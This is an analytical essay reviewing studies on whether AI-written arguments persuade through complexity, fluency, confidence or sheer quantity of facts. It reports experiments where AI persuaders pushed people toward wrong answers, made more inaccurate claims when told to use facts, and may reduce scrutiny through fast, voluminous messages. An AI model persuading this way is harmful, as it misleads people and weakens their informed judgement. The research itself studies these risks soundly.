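*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) also found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (g = 0.02), though individual studies varied a lot. So on average, AI text has no persuasive advantage that its complexity could explain. The only open question is why it isn't less persuasive, and that question arises only if readers find it harder to read.

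### A study of newspaper clicks

To support the idea that complexity can help, Carrasco-Farré cites a marketing study as evidence that social media content demanding more thought gets more engagement, but the study's finding was narrower.

*Scheduling Content on Social Media* (Kanuri, Chen and Sridhar, 2018) analysed 366 days of Facebook posts from a large American newspaper to find out when a newspaper should post its stories, judged by clicks on the links. Morning posts got the most clicks overall, about 8.8% more than afternoon posts, according to *JM Insights in the Classroom* (2019), a summary from the journal's publisher, the AMA.

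In Roddel (2018), *Capitalizing on sleep-wake cycle can drastically increase digital ad profits*, an article from Kanuri's university, Kanuri explains that people engaged more in the afternoon with posts that required more thought, such as opinion pieces and science stories. This finding is about the time of day, so it doesn't show that demanding posts got more clicks than easy ones.

The University of Notre Dame's *why the early bird gets the clicks* describes how the researchers used an automated text analysis tool to decide which posts were demanding, so this is another measure that doesn't come from readers. A click also isn't a sign of persuasion, because people click before they have read the article and may disagree with it.

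The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea of deeper thought. The researchers say that working memory is lowest in mid-afternoon. If demanding posts did best because readers were ready to think hard about them, they would more likely have done best in the morning.

### What readers say

The preprint *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read* measures how easy a text feels to read by asking its readers. Its four experiments compared persuasive messages by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with messages by people who weren't professional writers.

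In the first two experiments, the human messages had easier readability scores, but readers found GPT-4o's messages easier to read, rated them as more truthful and liked them more. In the third, the researchers chose human and GPT-4o messages with matching readability scores, and readers' ratings showed the same pattern.

The fourth experiment also matched the arguments in the human and GPT-4o messages, and GPT-4o's messages kept their advantage. Familiar arguments therefore can't be the whole explanation, even though a language model may tend to give the most typical reasons for a position, and familiar claims seem easier and truer whoever writes them.

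These results are the opposite of what we would expect if Carrasco-Farré's suggestion were right. They fit the older finding that people take ease as a sign of truth. But they don't prove that ease made the messages seem true, because readers rated both, and someone who liked a message might have called it easy for that reason. Liking a message or thinking it true is also different from changing one's mind. Professional writers might have done better than the amateurs.

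Other researchers have found much the same with different kinds of text. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared articles by professional fact-checkers and by three AI models about the same false claims. The AI articles scored as harder to read on two readability formulas. Then 99 Americans compared pairs of articles of similar length, without knowing that AI had written any of them. They said the AI article used clearer language in 62% of the 495 ratings, and found it more persuasive in 62%.

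Readers said the AI articles got to the point, left out unnecessary detail and had a calm tone. Some described the human articles as scattered or angry. A formula that counts syllables can't measure any of these qualities. An article with long words may still be easy to follow if readers learn from the first sentence whether the claim is true.

Readers were still more likely to call an AI article the clearer one when it had a lower Flesch–Kincaid grade relative to the human article beside it. Long words and sentences therefore seem to have made AI articles less clear to readers, but other qualities mattered more. This result is uncertain because the analysis also included a second, very similar formula, whose estimate pointed the other way (though not significantly), and the effects of two nearly identical measures are hard to separate.

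Zhou and colleagues calculated the overall readability gap from all 1,498 human articles, which averaged 765 words, but readers saw only human articles of 250 to 400 words. If these shorter articles were unusually easy or hard to read, the gap could have been different for the articles people read.

Experts had a similar preference in a study of scientific writing. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked GPT-3.5 to improve passages from papers about language technology. Its versions used longer words that people typically learn later in life, yet 20 researchers in the field judged these versions clearer than the originals (d = 0.38). They found no reliable difference in trustworthiness.

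In some prompts, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to make the passages more readable, so the study shows what an AI editor can do on request, not how AI writes by default. They also picked pairs that differed a lot, which may have exaggerated the preference.

Readers of Czech found AI text easier to read by a wider margin. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 people pairs of short passages, one from a human text and the other from GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants said the human passage was easier to read only about 30% of the time.

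The readers didn't know they were favouring the AI. Those who got no feedback on their guesses were far more likely to identify the human passage correctly when they had also found it easier to read, apparently because they assumed that a passage that reads well must be human. So a prejudice in favour of AI can't explain why they found its text easy.

Some of GPT-4o's passages may have been very simple. In the researchers' example, a mushroom expert says that he loves mushrooms, then that he loves their smell, shape and colours, and continues like this for several sentences. This is easy to read, but very different from a dense argument about economic policy.

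### Why long words might feel easy

The GPT-4o preprint explains its results by proposing that readers constantly guess how a text will continue, and that reading feels easy when their guesses are right. A language model writes by choosing words that are likely to come next, so its choices may often match readers' guesses.

Here are two ways to begin a sentence about the bridge:

> The deteriorating infrastructure represents a significant risk to public...

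> Every time I drive over that thing I get the...

The first sentence has much longer words, but almost everyone will expect it to end in "safety". The second is in everyday English, but it could end in "creeps", "shakes", "jitters" or something else. The readability formula rates the first sentence as harder because its words have more syllables, and doesn't account for how predictable it is.

Researchers measure this with *surprisal*, which is higher for less expected words:

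*surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)*

If readers would expect "safety" half the time, its surprisal is 1, and if they would expect "jitters" one time in 32, its surprisal is 5. People generally take longer to read words with higher surprisal, as they do with long or rare words.

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of property in text written by a July 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers gave the model 500 news articles and asked it to rewrite each one in its own words without adding or omitting facts. It refused four because of sensitive content, leaving 496 pairs of originals and rewrites.

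The rewrites used longer and rarer words, but those words were also more predictable in context, with surprisal about 6.5% lower. This is what the prediction-based account says should happen. To see how the two tendencies might balance out, the researchers trained a second AI model on recordings of people's eye movements, and used it to predict how long people would spend on each word:

| Average per article | Human original | AI rewrite | Average change |
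|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 511.2 | 496.4 | −2.7% |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Predicted time for the article | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |

According to these predictions, readers would spend slightly longer on each word but finish slightly sooner, because the rewrites were shorter. Greater predictability made up for only some of the extra time that longer words take. The result therefore supports only half of the prediction-based account, because AI text is more predictable but that doesn't seem to be enough to make each word quicker to read.

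The differences are also very small. When Cekini and colleagues tested their eye-movement model on new texts, its estimates were off by about 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, over four times the gap between the AI and human articles. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 496 pairs, but a consistent error wouldn't. The model might consistently misjudge AI writing because it was trained on data from people reading newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and encyclopedia-style texts. The study also didn't have people read the rewrites, so it can't show whether they felt easy to read.

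Predictable wording is a plausible explanation of why AI text feels easy to read, but it has not been well tested. The GPT-4o experiments varied who wrote the messages, not how predictable the words were. A direct test would take one set of arguments, vary the predictability of the wording while keeping word length the same, and ask people how easy each version was to read. It should also vary how the text is organised, because that is what readers of the health articles mentioned.

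### When AI text scores as harder

In most comparisons of persuasive writing, AI text scores as harder to read than human text. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that, in quiz experiments, AI messages were longer and scored as more complex than messages from human persuaders who had a financial incentive.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, found a particularly large gap in charity appeals. They asked GPT-4.5 and human writers to write social media posts of up to 280 characters for cancer charities. In two experiments, 658 and 642 participants read six posts each and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

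| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | Students and graduates trained in behavioural science | Ordinary Americans competing for a bonus |
| How much higher the AI posts' readability grade was (d) | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| Share of the bonus given to the average human post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Share of the bonus given to the average AI post | 14.2% | 13.3% |

The AI posts, which scored as harder to read, earned more in both experiments, and readers rated them as more persuasive. The gain in earnings was less than a third of a cent per post. The AI posts were also more positive and used more moral language, and the researchers did not ask how easy the posts felt to read.

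Readability grades mean little for texts this short. The AI posts averaged 36 words. A post of that length averages 12 words per sentence if it has three sentences and 18 if it has two. Changing one full stop to a comma would therefore raise the grade by 2.3 (0.39 × 6) without making the post noticeably harder to read. This can't easily explain a consistent gap across hundreds of posts, but it shows how readers could miss a large difference in grades.

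AI also tends to make arguments look harder to read when it edits them. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several models to improve student essays and other short argumentative texts. The models used longer words and usually shortened the texts, though they expanded very short ones. Larger models lowered the reading-ease scores, while smaller ones raised them.

However, the rewritten essays also had a shallower rhetorical structure, with fewer points nested inside other points, which Huber and Niklaus interpret as a sign that the text is easier to understand. A rewrite can therefore have harder wording but easier organisation, much like the health articles. Huber and Niklaus also report that the rewrites were more persuasive, but AI models gave those ratings, so they aren't evidence about human readers.

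AI text doesn't always score as harder to read, however. The communication researcher David Markowitz reported in 2024 that AI summaries of scientific papers were simpler than the originals. But *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short AI summaries were harder, by every formula it used, than both human summaries and the abstracts they were supposed to condense. Fitting a whole paper into a sentence or two encourages long sentences full of technical terms, though the human writers managed to avoid this.

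The answer can even depend on the formula. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compared human simplifications of biomedical text with those of two AI models, Mistral and QWen, and calculated grades in several ways:

| Who simplified the text | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Dale–Chall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12.70 | 9.40 |
| Mistral | 11.81 | 12.30 |
| QWen | 11.45 | 12.39 |

The AI text is about a year easier than the human text on the first formula but about three years harder on the second, Dale–Chall. Dale–Chall uses a list of familiar words, so the models apparently wrote shorter sentences or words without choosing more familiar ones. Anyone who reported only one formula could confidently conclude that the AI text was easier or that it was harder, depending on the formula.

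Models also differ from one another by far more than Claude 3 Opus differed from human writers. In *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025), high-school physics plans had an average reading grade level of 10.86 for ChatGPT, 11.03 for Gemini, 13.32 for Grok and 19.89 for Claude. Formatting may explain some of this spread, because a program that looks for full stops can count a bulleted list as one long sentence. But even the gap between Grok and Gemini is twice the gap between Claude 3 Opus and human writers in Carrasco-Farré's study.

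How hard AI-written text is to read also depends on the instructions. In an experiment with 59 people, Trott and Rivière found that GPT-4 Turbo could make a text easier or harder to read on request. A campaigner who wants plain English can therefore ask for it.

### Is AI text disfluent?

Disfluency is a feeling of difficulty, and the readers in these studies mostly didn't have it. In four separate lines of research, on messages, fact-checks, scientific passages and Czech prose, readers found AI text easier or clearer than human text. Each line of research has different weaknesses, so it would be odd if all four had missed a feeling of difficulty. On this evidence, Carrasco-Farré's proposed explanation fails at its first step, which is that AI text feels harder to read.

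The complexity gap is also so small that readers probably wouldn't notice it, let alone take it as a reason to think harder. Claude's arguments were about one grade harder than the human ones, with three extra words per sentence, whereas the two wordings of the bridge leaflet are about 14 grades apart. Even Carpenter's heavy rewriting of the message about the Ukrainian candidate made it feel only about one point harder on a seven-point scale.

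This conclusion is less certain for the newest models. Readers rated only text from GPT-4o and older systems. For the most recent text in these comparisons, GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites, we have only predicted reading times, which barely differ from those for human text. A reader might also find a particular AI text hard, such as a lesson plan at a grade 20 reading level or an answer full of unfamiliar medical terms. That wouldn't show that AI text is harder in general, because a human expert could have written something just as hard.

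None of the comparisons of how easy the text felt tested whether readers had understood it, and people tend to overrate their knowledge when material seems easy. If AI text combines long, unfamiliar words with a smooth, predictable style, some readers may miss part of an argument without noticing. They would then be less able to weigh the argument, as they would be with hard text, but would lack the feeling of difficulty that might have warned them to slow down.

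## What makes AI-written arguments persuasive

AI-written arguments may be persuasive because AI models tend to write more than people do, sound more confident and supply more facts. Researchers have tested these explanations more directly than complexity, and the best evidence is for the effect of supplying more facts. A feeling of difficulty probably isn't what makes AI text persuasive, since readers mostly find it easy to read.

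Explaining AI's persuasive advantage also assumes that it has one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found almost none on average, but its search for studies ended in May 2025. It included 12 comparisons from seven studies. Nine of the comparisons used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-4, and in seven of the 12, people read a single message instead of chatting with the model.

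The researchers also tried to work out why AI did better in some studies than in others. A statistical model using the type of AI, the format and the topic accounted for 82% of the differences, with AI doing better in conversations than in single messages. But the model estimated five effects from 12 results, so it could easily have been fitting noise. Its estimates also put GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4 in persuasiveness, which is hard to believe. The researchers add that these studies almost never measured what went on in readers' minds.

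### A quiz with a persuader

One study that did find an advantage was the quiz experiment by Jiacheng Liu, Francesco Salvi, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 Americans ten questions with two possible answers each. One asked whether the first man to swim the English Channel was called Ederle. (He wasn't. Gertrude Ederle was the first woman to do it.)

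Of these people, 180 worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a text chat with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The persuader had to argue for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong one on the others. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans won £10 bonuses, twice the basic payment.

| The persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
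|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% |

These figures include people who would have given the same answer anyway. People who worked alone got about 70% right. From that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised and lowered it by 7.8 points in the same two cases.

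Claude's lead was much more robust when it argued for wrong answers. When the researchers left out 12 very easy questions, its lead for right answers was no longer significant (p = .113). In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders from the first experiment only when it argued for wrong answers, and that comparison wasn't randomised.

The lead also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly one point per question. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less afterwards (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). They may have learned to distrust it, or they may have followed it less because they knew more.

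A quiz is an unusual test of persuasion because few people mind being wrong about general knowledge, such as facts about the English Channel. But using one allowed the researchers to see whether persuasion left people better or worse informed.

### Words of certainty

Claude's messages in the quiz scored as harder to read than the human persuaders' messages, with a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 8.2 compared with 3.5. But grade 8 is not hard to read, and the human arguments that Carrasco-Farré analysed averaged about grade 12. The human persuaders in the quiz scored so low because they typed short chat messages, totalling about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70.

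Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to look for features that could explain Claude's lead. They tested word count, emotional tone and the density of hedges, boosters and maximizers. Hedges, such as "maybe", express doubt. Boosters, such as "deeply", strengthen a statement, and maximizers, such as "completely", take it to the extreme.

With all five features in one model, these were the estimates:

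| Feature | Points of Claude's lead it accounts for | p |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 4.84 | .123 |
| Maximizers | 1.41 | .005 |
| Boosters | 0.30 | .482 |
| Hedges | −0.18 | .676 |
| Emotional tone | −0.17 | .299 |
| Everything else | 1.73 | .628 |

Maximizers were the only significant mediator, but they account for less than a fifth of Claude's lead of about eight points. The estimate for length is more than three times the estimate for maximizers, but its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 10.9, so length might have mattered a great deal or not at all. The interval is this wide because Claude wrote so much more than the humans that the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of everything else about Claude.

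The researchers described readability grades, sentence length and difficult words but didn't test them as mediators, so these measures don't appear in that table. They conclude that "verbosity or complexity" isn't enough by itself, but their analysis tested only verbosity. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether complexity helped Claude, even though it looks like a test of Carrasco-Farré's proposal.

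The result for maximizers is also only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the persuaders but not their wording. A persuader might write "absolutely!" because the quiz taker has just agreed, in which case the agreement caused the expression of certainty. Persuaders who use maximizers might also have some other habit that persuades people. DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive, so expressing certainty is not enough on its own.

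A larger set of experiments counts against this explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than human persuaders in political conversations while using fewer maximizers and boosters. The models also used fewer hedges, but adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce their lead. Perhaps certainty matters more in a quiz, where someone who has no idea of the answer may be glad of a partner who sounds sure, but it can't explain in general why AI persuades.

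### Packing in facts

The main evidence that facts make AI-written arguments persuasive comes from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

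The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Telling a model to provide lots of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than the plain instruction.

They then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more of these claims also persuaded more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, but the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to an almost perfect one.

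The researchers assigned the strategies at random, so it is safe to conclude that asking for facts made the models more persuasive. It is less certain that the facts themselves caused this, because a model prompted to supply evidence may also write more, sound more expert or stay closer to the subject.

Training also affected how persuasive the chatbots were. The researchers trained a second AI model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, they had each chatbot draft at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made the freely available Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, enough for a small one to be about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model.

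That training added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would be worth about a third of a point, so most of its gain must have come from something else, such as better choice of arguments. Facts still look like the most important single factor the researchers found. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the differences in persuasion between their treatments.

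The gains came at a cost in accuracy. Using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, the researchers rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. The most persuasive models did worse when told to use facts:

| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts | Accurate claims, other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
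| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The false claims don't seem to have made the arguments more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the most likely explanation is that models become less accurate when prompted to produce more facts.

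Facts also complicate the question of complexity, because adding them makes a text score as harder to read. Here is the bridge leaflet with some evidence in it:

> The city should close the bridge because inspectors found in March that rust had eaten through a third of the steel in its main cables.

The Flesch–Kincaid grade has risen from about 5 to about 9, although none of the words is difficult. If this version persuades more people, the inspection is presumably the reason. A researcher who compared only readability grades might conclude that the text was more persuasive because it was harder to read.

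### Slowing AI down

The 2026 experiments came closer to testing the amount of information directly. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders, again in text conversations about UK policy. The humans were ordinary online workers, people who had advanced through a 1,154-person tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions.

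AI was more persuasive than every human group. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but they were still 4 to 6 points less persuasive than AI on the 100-point scale, depending on the analysis. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The AI models wrote longer messages than the debaters and sent them faster. So in the second experiment, the researchers made some of the models roughly match the debaters' message length and response time. They also coached 43 of the debaters by showing them what AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

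| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Points behind full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The slowed-down AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, so something about writing a lot, quickly, gave the models their lead. Because the researchers randomly assigned the limits, this is the strongest evidence in this area about why AI persuades.

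The experiment doesn't settle which change mattered, because the limits made messages shorter and slower at the same time and also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. If the models kept their usual vocabulary in short messages, then long words alone weren't enough to beat good human debaters, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

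The researchers think the number of claims explains most of AI's lead. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasion. The fit is close, but it rests on only 13 points, and averaging removes nearly all the variation between individual people.

One result doesn't fit the link between the number of claims and persuasion. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they then made between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and persuaded people equally well. If persuasion had risen with claims as it did elsewhere in the experiment, the AI would have won by roughly two points, which is above the 95% interval's upper limit of 1.6 points. The debaters therefore seem to have made more persuasive claims, or to have had some other strength that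 counting claims misses.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. People who talked to it gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who talked to a canvasser.

### What readers think of the author

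Facts might persuade people by making the writer seem knowledgeable. Readers do get that impression from AI-written text, even when they don't know AI wrote it.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in late 2022. In two of the experiments, people read a message by either an AI model or an ordinary person, in favour of a ban on smoking or assault weapons. In at least the first of these, the human writers were competing for a $100 bonus. The AI and human messages raised support by about the same amount, 2 to 4 points out of 100.

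About 94% of those who read an AI message in the second experiment thought a human had written it. Even so, readers rated the AI messages' authors as better informed, more logical and less angry, and human authors as more unique and better at vivid storytelling. These gaps were mostly small, from about 3 to 9 points out of 100.

A mediation analysis suggested that the AI and human messages achieved the same result in different ways. Readers tended to be more persuaded by AI messages when they saw the author as informed, logical and calm, and by human messages when they saw the author as unique and original. Bai and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. Readers who had come to support the smoking ban might have rated the message's author as logical because they now agreed.

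The AI messages scored about one grade level harder to read than the human ones (12.3 compared with 11.1), about the same gap as Carrasco-Farré found. Their sentences were, if anything, slightly shorter, so the difference came from longer words. Again, the harder text was equally persuasive, which is consistent with almost any theory.

AI models often appeal to logic even when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models, using questions from Reddit. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% of popular human comments on the same posts. People used negative emotions and personal experience more than the models did. Another AI model labelled the techniques, and length may explain part of the difference, since a long reply has more room for every technique than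 a short comment. The study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

People's beliefs about an AI can make its arguments less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which some people were warned that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%. Most of the effect remained, so people were not simply deferring to a source they trusted. But besides lowering their trust, the warning may have led them to expect bias and look for flaws in the arguments.

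### Weighing facts or counting them

A conversation full of facts could persuade people in two ways. They might weigh each fact, which would be systematic processing, or they might just assume that a case with so many facts must be strong.

Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their 2026 data. They also mention the possibility that a model making 37 claims is more likely to hit on the one that a particular person cares about.

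An experiment could separate weighing from counting by varying both the number of facts and their strength. Suppose the strong facts about the bridge come from inspections, and the weak ones are about bridges in other countries. These invented figures show how many points people's opinions might move:

| | 5 strong facts | 20 strong facts | 5 weak facts | 20 weak facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People weigh the facts | 5 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
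| People count the facts | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 |

If people judge an argument by how strong its facts are, adding many weak facts should not make it more persuasive and might backfire. But 20 weak facts should persuade them more than five strong ones if they go by the number of facts.

In the 2026 conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to say that the partner had made things up (r = 0.05). These findings don't settle whether people count claims or weigh them, because a false claim can still be a strong argument. For example, a reader who weighs evidence carefully but has no inspection report will be convinced by a claim that rust has eaten through half the steel, even if the true figure is a tenth.

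When the researchers slowed the AI down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned both fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as ratings of how understood they felt or how much they enjoyed the chat. This fits slightly better with the idea that people weigh the arguments, because they felt they were getting less substance. But someone who judges by quantity would also rate a shorter case as weaker.

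The speed itself might matter too. A full-speed AI sending six messages of 294 words gives people around 1,800 words to read in about a quarter of an hour. The researchers suggest that this leaves less chance to think of objections. If so, AI persuades people partly by *reducing* scrutiny, the reverse of what Carrasco-Farré proposed.

### Does talking to AI make people think harder?

Conversation is another possible route to careful thought. Someone who has to reply to an argument can't just skim it.

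In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each with about 1,850 Americans, in which GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on politics in schools. Some people read a general message and others read one tailored to their background. The rest had a six-turn conversation with the model, which either argued directly or asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change their views.

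The general message did as well as any other treatment. Most of the treatments moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and the question-asking approach was often the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect differences between treatments of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they probably didn't miss a big advantage for conversation.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, a 41% larger effect. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.6 points, or 52%.

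The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to say for certain why their results differ. Judging by Hackenburg's percentages, even the single messages moved people by about 7 points, far more than anything in Argyle's experiments, where every message to someone with an opinion argued against it. Argyle's conversations lasted a few minutes at most, while Hackenburg's averaged nine. The question-asking model was also instructed not to introduce any new arguments. If much of the persuasion comes from information, a longer conversation should help because it contains more information, and a conversation without any should do badly. That would explain both results without assuming that anyone thought harder.

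Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories such as the elaboration likelihood model may need revising, but their results don't require that, because in this model more thought makes only strong arguments more persuasive. The researchers kept the arguments much the same across treatments. This was sensible for comparing formats, but it meant they couldn't test whether people in the conversations weighed the arguments more carefully. They acknowledge that chatting is only one way to encourage thought.

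### Who is persuaded

If AI persuades by supplying information, people who know little about an issue should be the easiest to move. The 2026 experiments partly support this, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. But less knowledgeable people would also find it harder to spot a bad argument, so the gap doesn't show that they learned anything true.

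AI also won over more opponents. Among people who began by disagreeing, 48% switched sides after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. This is evidence against the idea that AI mostly strengthens the views of people who already agree. Messages from the much older models in Bai's study, however, did work better on people who initially supported the policy.

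Tailoring messages to individuals, which many people worry about, seems to add little to their persuasiveness. Argyle's tailored messages were no better than the general one, and in the 2025 experiments personalisation added only about 0.4 points.

Personality may make some difference. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 people talk to one of four AI models on four occasions. Most people's convictions stayed fairly stable. People who trusted AI more, were more agreeable or outgoing, or had a higher need for cognition tended to report changing their minds more.

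The last of these may count against the idea that AI persuades mainly by overwhelming people or impressing them with quantity, because people who enjoy thinking ought then to be harder to persuade. But it is a correlation, and it relies on people's own reports of how much they had changed. People who enjoy thinking may be more willing to say that an argument affected them. The "only" in the title is also too strong for differences in degree.

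### How long it lasts

Opinions that people have thought through should last longer, so how long a change of opinion lasts could be a clue to whether AI made people think. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when the researchers went back to 2,782 people from the newer political experiments, typically ten months after they had taken part. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead over humans was still significant, at 1.5 points. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about giving after four and a half months.

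The researchers point out that AI's effect didn't fade faster than the humans', as it should have if AI had persuaded people with less thought. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that AI made people think more. If the human effect had shrunk in the same proportion as AI's, it would be about 1 point, well within the margin of error around the 0.4 they measured. And when around 85% of an effect has disappeared, it is hard to tell from the remainder how people were thinking ten months earlier.

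## Whether added effort makes readers of AI text more careful

Several researchers have proposed deliberately slowing readers down, which might help if AI persuades people partly by giving them more than they have time to check. They mainly worry about overreliance, or accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, but they start their argument from fluency.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, describe a "fluency trap" in which readers still treat polished prose as a sign of competence, even though AI now produces it with almost no effort. Polish was a rough sign of competence when it took education and effort. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue that designers have removed every obstacle between people and the AI's answer, and should put some back. For example, a program could show several AI systems disagreeing, with one playing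 devil's advocate.

Xu and colleagues offer an argument but no data from readers. They used a computer to classify 1,223 research papers and found that 67.3% of those from 2026 favoured effortless design. That shows what researchers are working on, but not whether obstacles make anyone more careful.

The premise that AI text is easy to read may also be outdated. Readers have mostly found AI text easier than human text, but the AI text they read came from GPT-4o and older models. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examined nine more advanced models. All nine used rare word sequences more often than human writers did. Most also used more stacked nouns (such as "bridge cable corrosion inspection report") and put more distance between words that belong together. Such features tend to slow readers down, which would be good if difficulty made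 people more careful, but counting them doesn't show how hard the text feels.

### Two kinds of effort

Suppose an AI wrote the leaflet about the rusting bridge. A designer could print it in jumbled capitals, or could ask readers to name an assumption in the argument before they move on. Both would require more effort from readers, but only the question would direct that effort at the argument.

Earlier experiments with puzzles give some reason to prefer the question. Hard fonts didn't improve people's answers, but a plain instruction to reflect did.

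### Harder AI output

No experiment seems to have put an AI's answers into harder-to-read fonts or wording and counted how many of its errors people accepted, though one may exist in the psychology or medical literature. Tracy and colleagues' font experiments come fairly close, but they mostly used meaningless text instead of an AI's answers.

The closest test with an AI assistant used mazes. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its choice either by highlighting the path on the maze or by listing directions, such as "left, left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could catch the mistake.

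Among 340 people, those with the written directions accepted more wrong answers and did no better than people who got no explanation. They seem to have decided that checking the awkward directions wasn't worth the trouble, although on the alarm hypothesis the awkwardness should have made them suspicious. In another of the experiments, raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents made people accept fewer wrong answers. This fits Chaiken's view that people think harder when more is at stake.

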